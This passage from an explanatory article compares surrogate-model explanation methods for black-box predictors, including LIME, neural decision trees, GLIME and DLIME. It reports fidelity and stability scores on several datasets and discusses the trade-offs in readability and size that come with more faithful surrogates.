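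5. It extracts a list of feature importances or a set of rules.

The black-box model in their experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. They measured fidelity as R² on perturbed points around the instance. Stability was the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that two lists of importances have the same proportions. A selection of their eight datasets shows how the surrogates compared:

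| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Across all eight datasets, average fidelity was 0.51 for the linear surrogate, 0.60 for the ordinary tree and 0.75 for the neural tree. The linear surrogate beat the neural tree only on Ames Housing. GLIME, which also uses a linear surrogate, had higher fidelity than the neural tree on Ames Housing and Breast Cancer, so better sampling can sometimes improve fidelity more than a better surrogate does.

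The definition of fidelity doesn't require the test points to be separate from those used to fit the surrogate. This matters more for a tree than for a linear model, because a tree is more flexible and can follow its own training points closely.

### What the extra fidelity costs the reader

In an ordinary decision tree, each test sends the instance one way, so a person can follow a single path from the root to a leaf. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that a neural tree stays readable for the same reason, but their experiments set γ to 1. If features are scaled from 0 to 1, a value 0.1 above the threshold then gives tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, where an ordinary test would give 1. Unless training sharpens the tests again, every leaf contributes to the output, and a single path describes only part of the calculation.

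The surrogate also gets larger. For a table with ten columns, a linear surrogate has 11 numbers. An ordinary tree with eight leaves has seven tests, and a reader needs about three of them for one instance. The equivalent network has 150 weights and offsets if training can adjust every connection.

NDT-LIME can hide this complexity by showing only a list of importances, but then the fidelity score no longer describes what the user sees. The 0.960 on California Housing is the fidelity of the whole network, and nobody can reproduce the network's outputs from eight importances. A linear surrogate's R² may be lower, but it measures the fit of the model whose coefficients appear in the bar chart.

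The stability scores also need careful interpretation. On Digits, a similarity of 0.816 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between two explanations of the same prediction, compared with 11 degrees for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that such variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That variation would help only someone who ran the method many times and could recognise the best result.

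High stability is equally weak evidence of a good explanation. The program in the earlier example, which gives every applicant the same list, would score 1 on both stability and regularity, the third measure in these experiments, which compares an explanation with those of the nearest neighbours. Neither formula includes the black-box model's output, so neither measure can detect that the program ignores it. DLIME scored 1.000 for stability on all eight datasets because it draws no random points, but its fidelity was 0.260 on California Housing and 0.285 on Digits.

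People may not be able to use the more faithful surrogate, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report no test with readers. Han and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The ten people who rated GLIME above LIME compared explanations of the same linear form, so their ratings don't show whether people can use trees. A more direct test would show people an explanation, change the input and ask them to predict the black-box model's new output. The results would again depend on how far the researchers moved the input.
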